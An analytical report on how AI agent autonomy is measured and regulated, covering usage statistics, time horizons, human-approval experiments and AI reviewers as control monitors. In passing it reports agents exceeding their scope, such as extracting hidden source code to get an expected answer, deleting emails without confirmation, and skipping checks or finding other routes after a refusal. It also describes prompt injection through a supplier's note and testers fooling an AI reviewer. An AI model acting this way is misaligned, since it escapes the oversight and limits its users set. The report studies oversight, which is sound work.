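People were less involved in complex tasks. They were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

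The sample also overrepresents agents that make many calls. An agent that edits files 500 times counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single bank transfer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and all the calls used one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Other developers' agents, or later ones, may behave differently.

### Measurements from outside Anthropic

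Jellyfish, a company that links data about coding agents to its customers' GitHub records, separately measured Claude Code sessions through late April 2026. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median session length of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. An outside company's data therefore also show many very short runs and a few long ones, although for the same product.

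Jellyfish concludes that new models extend the longest runs, which seems to contradict Anthropic's finding of steady growth, but Jellyfish's own data support that conclusion only weakly. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th-percentile turn stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. It rose above 150 minutes soon after users began to adopt Opus 4.7, then settled near 90, within the earlier range. Users may have experimented with the new model for a while without permanently changing their habits.

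Some of the longest runs involved little work. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests and deployment to finish, and another only made a routine check every ten minutes. Anthropic's turn lengths also measure elapsed time, so they may include similar waiting.

Jellyfish Research also measured supervision, defined as the share of a turn during which a person is actively involved. That share was 30% or less in 9% of ordinary turns but in 83% of the longest ones. Part of this difference comes from turn length alone, because two minutes of typing is half of a four-minute turn but about 2% of a 90-minute one. The data also can't distinguish a user who interrupts to stop the agent from one who adds information.

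Interviews can explain some of what the usage records leave out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed software practitioners and found that how closely they oversee their agents changes with the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have. Some skipped the reasoning that the agent displayed because there was too much of it. An engineer with a deadline may therefore give the same coding agent more autonomy than usual without changing its settings.

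Evidence of this kind is still scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, finds that most earlier work on oversight is either conceptual or relies on controlled experiments with artificial tasks. Few independent results are therefore available to confirm or contradict Anthropic's figures, especially outside programming.

### Why a time horizon is not an autonomy level

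People often confuse these measurements with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length here is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model runs. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's estimate of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model at a 50% success rate.

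Suppose the coding agent takes 20 minutes to complete a job that would take an engineer five hours. METR's measure counts five hours and Anthropic's counts 20 minutes. If the engineer interrupts halfway, Anthropic's figure drops to 10 minutes, but the model's time horizon stays the same because METR tests models without human interaction.

Jellyfish Research mistakes METR's trend for a trend in how long agents run, and extrapolates it to predict agents that run for four hours on a single task by the end of 2026. METR's trend could continue while running times fell, if models became faster at the same work.

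Anthropic compares METR's five hours with its own 99.9th percentile, by then about 42 minutes, and concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It notes that the two measures aren't directly comparable, and the comparison is weak support for such a gap because a 42-minute run may cover work that would take a person all day. The five hours is also for a 50% success rate. At 80%, Opus 4.5's time horizon was only 27 minutes, and a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised will probably want a success rate above 50%. The experience of Anthropic's staff, who intervened less and got better results, is stronger evidence of a gap.

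Time horizons have since become longer and harder to estimate. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. They did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

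A long time horizon is a reason to ask what an agent could do if people left it alone. It doesn't show whether people actually do so, so a regulator who used it to set an autonomy level would be measuring capability rather than autonomy in use.

### What a level fixed before release leaves out

Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises. The model contributes by stopping to ask, the user by approving or interrupting, and the product through its default settings and controls. The data show that all three matter, but not how much each matters. Anthropic could learn more by randomly assigning some new users a different default and comparing how often each group later turns on automatic approval.

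A certifier can examine the model and the product before release, but users also affect an agent's autonomy through the settings they choose afterwards. If an engineer turns on automatic approval six months later, a coding agent deploys code without a person signing off, and its certificate stays the same. A trigger based on the most autonomous setting available would cover this case, but it would apply equally to cautious users.

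A trigger could instead be based on use. For example, a rule could require extra safeguards once more than 30% of a company's sessions run with full automatic approval. At the rates Anthropic found, a group of new users would start below that threshold and could cross it as they gained experience. Such a rule would track the autonomy agents exercise much more closely, but the safeguards would start only after many unsupervised sessions, which is late for a precaution. The regulator would also depend on whoever holds the session records to provide them.

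*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to relax approval requirements over time as an agent's performance justifies it, instead of fixing autonomy levels in advance. Requiring the evidence first is important because people in the Claude Code data relaxed their approvals without having to show anyone that the agent's performance justified it. A rule could combine the two approaches by withholding automatic approval of deployments until the company has a record of reliable supervised deployments. Anthropic, which advises against requiring human approval for every action, also wants more monitoring after release.

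Agents can also exercise more autonomy than people granted them. In several tests in 2026, agents acted outside their authorised scope. For example, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed an expected answer.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026 Anthropic published another graded measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Its scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates the automation of each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, makes corrections and approves the output. At level 5, it works with little or no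 human involvement. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective".

By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic based the ratings on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records for July, including Slack messages. It organised the tasks into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

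The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change in how people work. If many tasks were just below the boundary between levels 3 and 4 in February, a small reduction in supervision could have moved many of them to level 4. A regulator who attached a duty to level 4 would then see a surge in the tasks it covered, even though staff had noticed only a gradual change in their work.

"A human supervises" may also cover very different amounts of attention. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 decisions, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went on to people. These figures cover the company's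 safety monitoring, and the staff who assign the tasks may review much more.

The biggest weakness is that the developer's own model did the rating. Claude might make the same misjudgement in every rating, which a larger sample wouldn't correct. Anthropic had used the same method in February and in a January report on the economic uses of Claude, for which the company asked Claude how much autonomy people had given it (Anthropic, 2026). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

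Staff surveys can also be weak evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how employees used the model. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found that human researchers remained in control and that most of the speed-up came from using AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. These findings are consistent with an index that has most work at level 3 and none at level 5, but they don't confirm the 26%. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder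 to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

If a legal duty depended on the share of work at level 4, Anthropic would choose the list of tasks, the model that rates them and its instructions. An outside assessor could test the result by drawing a random sample of the 378 detailed categories, having people rate them from the same records, and publishing how often their ratings matched Claude's. Anthropic would have to give the assessor access to its internal messages.

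## Whether human approval makes the lower levels safer

Most scales give an agent a lower level if a person has to approve its actions. A regulator who asks for lighter safeguards at those levels assumes that approvals stop harmful actions. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that people miss many harmful actions.

### What an approval has to do

Requiring human approval prevents harm only if the agent stops before it acts, the request shows what the action will do, a person able to judge the action refuses it when it is wrong, and the refusal keeps the agent from carrying it out.

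Some agents act without waiting for approval, even when told to ask for it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, only for it to begin deleting messages from her inbox. Her instruction was only text, and no software enforced it. Other users turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

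In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the approval request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line.

Even an exact description of an action may not show the person approving it that it breaks a rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and several steps later the agent asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable,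 so nothing in the request shows that the file breaks the user's rule.

Refusing an action may not prevent it either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another path after a person turns them down. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that tried again with an option to skip a check after its deployment failed that check. If an engineer refuses to let the coding agent deploy its tax fix, the agent might merge the fix into a branch that another program deploys overnight.

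### How often people catch a bad request

Four recent experiments measured whether people refuse when they should. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports one with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks missed. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and varied how much information each group saw. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

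| Experiment | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command in a session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden faults in finished code | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary request | 20 volunteers | Six harmful requests among 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 20 volunteers | Six harmful requests among 12 | 76% |
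| Yan, a request for every action | 34 people outside software | Seven unrequested actions among 18 | 60% |

The table can't be used to rank the reviewers because their tasks differ too much. But people caught the smallest share of bad requests where those requests were rarest, and dangerous requests are probably rarer still in ordinary use, so the higher figures may be too optimistic. However, some of the approvals in Yan's experiment may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 people who had to allow or refuse every action, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful. That explanation is less plausible for the 12 of them who let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

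Approval also reduces risk less if reviewers miss most errors. The earlier comparison of invented agents assumed reviewers catch nine errors in ten, which cut the payment agent's expected loss from $1,000 per action to $100. If they caught only 13.6%, the loss would still be $864.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 study of flight crews who followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and who cross-checked less when automation was present. The bias persists with newer systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them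 took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

The evidence is weaker for experts doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on realistic tasks, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Anthropic's testers also had little at stake, since they weren't working on their own projects. An engineer who will be held responsible for wrong invoices may read more carefully.

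Expertise only partly solves this problem. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers found 57% of the hidden faults and beginners found 17%. In 79% of the cases where people missed a fault, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A certifier would therefore learn little by asking engineers whether they had reviewed a change properly.

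Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes with answering many requests. The evidence people cite most often for it is the share of requests that users approve, which Anthropic first put at 93% for Claude Code, and in August 2026 at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach.

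The experiment with paid testers is better evidence. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue seems real, but it can't be the main problem in this experiment, because testers missed about 83% even early in a session. Yan's results also cast doubt on the idea that fewer requests make people more careful. One group wrote standing rules, which reduced its requests from 18 to an average of 10.9. It approved 67% of the unrequested actions it saw, compared with 40% in the group that had to allow or refuse every action. However, 18 actions may be too few to tire anyone, and not all participants with standing rules were randomly assigned.

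Attention can also fade after a success. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The samples are small, but a reliable agent mostly succeeds, so its reviewer may be least attentive when the rare mistake arrives.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage also builds up over longer periods, because people who supervise automation lose the skills they need to judge it. They add that developers who treat approvals as a sign of success could end up training agents to produce plans that are easy to skim. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, but if it occurred, approval rates would rise while review got worse.

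### The dispute over mandatory approval

In its study of autonomy in use, Anthropic argued that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers to test whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when necessary. Its usage data fit this view, since experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which doesn't come from a vendor, goes further, calling approval of each action in a long task "impossible by construction".

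Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells the agent that approvals slow down. It reported the experiment with paid testers in a product announcement for auto mode, which replaces most approvals with an automated check. According to the same announcement, business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

Some of Anthropic's other evidence is also weaker than it looks. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic says only that "a model" graded the sessions, so the grader may have been one of its own. Independent experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues support Anthropic's general point that people miss a lot, although the catch rates in them were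 much higher.

Anthropic's alternative test is hard to apply. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, finds that overseeing an agent requires auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it beforehand, and that each method has limits. The Social Science Research Council's summary lists four requirements for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, the ability to see its actions, control over its behaviour and intervention in time. An assessor would have to check all of these for each deployment, and some of them for each user. It would be as easy for a company to declare that its engineers can intervene as to declare a low autonomy level.

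A narrower rule avoids much of this difficulty by requiring human approval only for a short list of irreversible actions. An outsider can confirm from the deployment tool's settings that the rule is in force, which is much easier than confirming a general ability to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues similarly advise developers to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. Anthropic's objection to approving every action doesn't apply to this rule, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

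Under the narrower rule, an assessor can verify that somebody approved, but not that they paid attention. J3016 has the same gap when a driver stops watching the road. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and recording whether the reviewer catches them. If an engineer catches 15 of 20 planted faults, the assessor can estimate a catch rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 91%. That estimate is imprecise, but it measures the reviewer's performance, which neither a declared level nor a job description does. Mitchell and colleagues also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit from the approval, whereas the engineer with the tax complaint would like to close it.

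### Approving the tax fix

The coding agent has corrected the rounding on invoices and is ready to deploy. Under Anthropic's test, the company could let it deploy alone if an engineer can monitor the release and intervene. If the release reaches every customer within a minute and the invoices go out overnight, the engineer can withdraw a faulty fix only after the damage is done. The company could release it to 1% of customers first and wait a day to give the engineer time to intervene. But a wrong rounding rule wouldn't set off an alarm, so the engineer would have to compare invoices to notice it.

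Under the narrower rule, the deployment tool waits for the engineer's approval. This prevents harm only if the request helps the engineer see the mistake, and "Deploy version 412?" does not. Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers approved 55% of harmful requests when they saw a short description, 43% when they also saw the exact details, and 33% when they also saw the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. They approved 24% when the same facts were organised around the action's consequences, though this last improvement could be due to chance. Based on these results, the request for the tax fix could show the customer's complaint, the rounding rule the agent chose, and three invoices before and after the change.

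Reviewers took a median of 33 seconds to decide when the request showed the action's consequences, and 16 seconds when it gave a short description. The difference hardly matters for one deployment a day, but reviewing 200 edits at 33 seconds each would take nearly two hours. Reviewers who saw the consequences also refused slightly more harmless requests.

The narrower rule is therefore better for deployment, and Anthropic's argument is better for edits, which the company can undo before they reach anyone. Some users already work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual review for work that touches other teams. But even with the best display, a quarter of harmful requests got through, so approval shouldn't be the only safeguard. The company could also have a program recalculate last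 month's invoices before each release.

### When the approver is another AI

Companies have started to hand approval to AI systems. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access, and a separate AI agent reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, so only three actions reached a person.

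In Anthropic's experiment, an AI reviewer did much better than people. It blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted. The human testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding their reviews to the AI's would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

In other tests, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task, while an earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented, for example by treating a request to "clean up" a code change as permission to overwrite its history. OpenAI's reviewer also checks for consent and can approve even a high-risk action if it finds sufficient authorisation from the user, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*.

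OpenAI and Anthropic both warn against relying completely on their AI reviewers. Testers at OpenAI misled its reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its reviewer sees, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. A flaw in an AI reviewer also affects more companies than one tired engineer would, because every company that uses the reviewer is exposed to the same flaw.

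AI approvers create a separate problem for autonomy levels. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, even if that is another AI. If the software company adds a supervising agent that passes on the complaint and approves each step, the coding agent can score as low as Level 1 even though no person has seen the complaint or any of the steps. This definition suits engineers who combine agents and need to know how each one treats its caller. In a trigger, it would let a company avoid safeguards by adding a second agent.

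Oddly, OpenAI's reviewer wouldn't lower the level in the same way. It doesn't make the request, so it isn't the user and its approvals don't count as user involvement. Two companies with equally good AI review could therefore have different autonomy levels, depending on which agent handed over the task.

Handoffs between agents can also hide what a person wanted. Anthropic notes that a subordinate agent receives the supervising agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the task at the handoff, while it can still compare the task with what the person asked for.

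A rule could close the gap with wording like this:

> An action has human approval only if a natural person with the power to refuse it approves that specific action before it takes effect. Any AI system that requests, reviews or approves the action counts as part of the agent.

The first sentence excludes supervising agents, standing permissions and automatic replies. Under the second, the assessor rates the whole chain, from the last decision a person made to the effect on customers. If the coding agent and its supervisor never consult anyone, they would together be at Level 5, whatever level the coding agent has on its own.

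Under this wording, a company's use of AI review doesn't affect the level an assessor assigns. AI review did well against human testers, so it should still count, but as a safeguard. A trigger could require independent review of every deployment above a certain level, and an AI reviewer could qualify by catching a stated share of planted faults.
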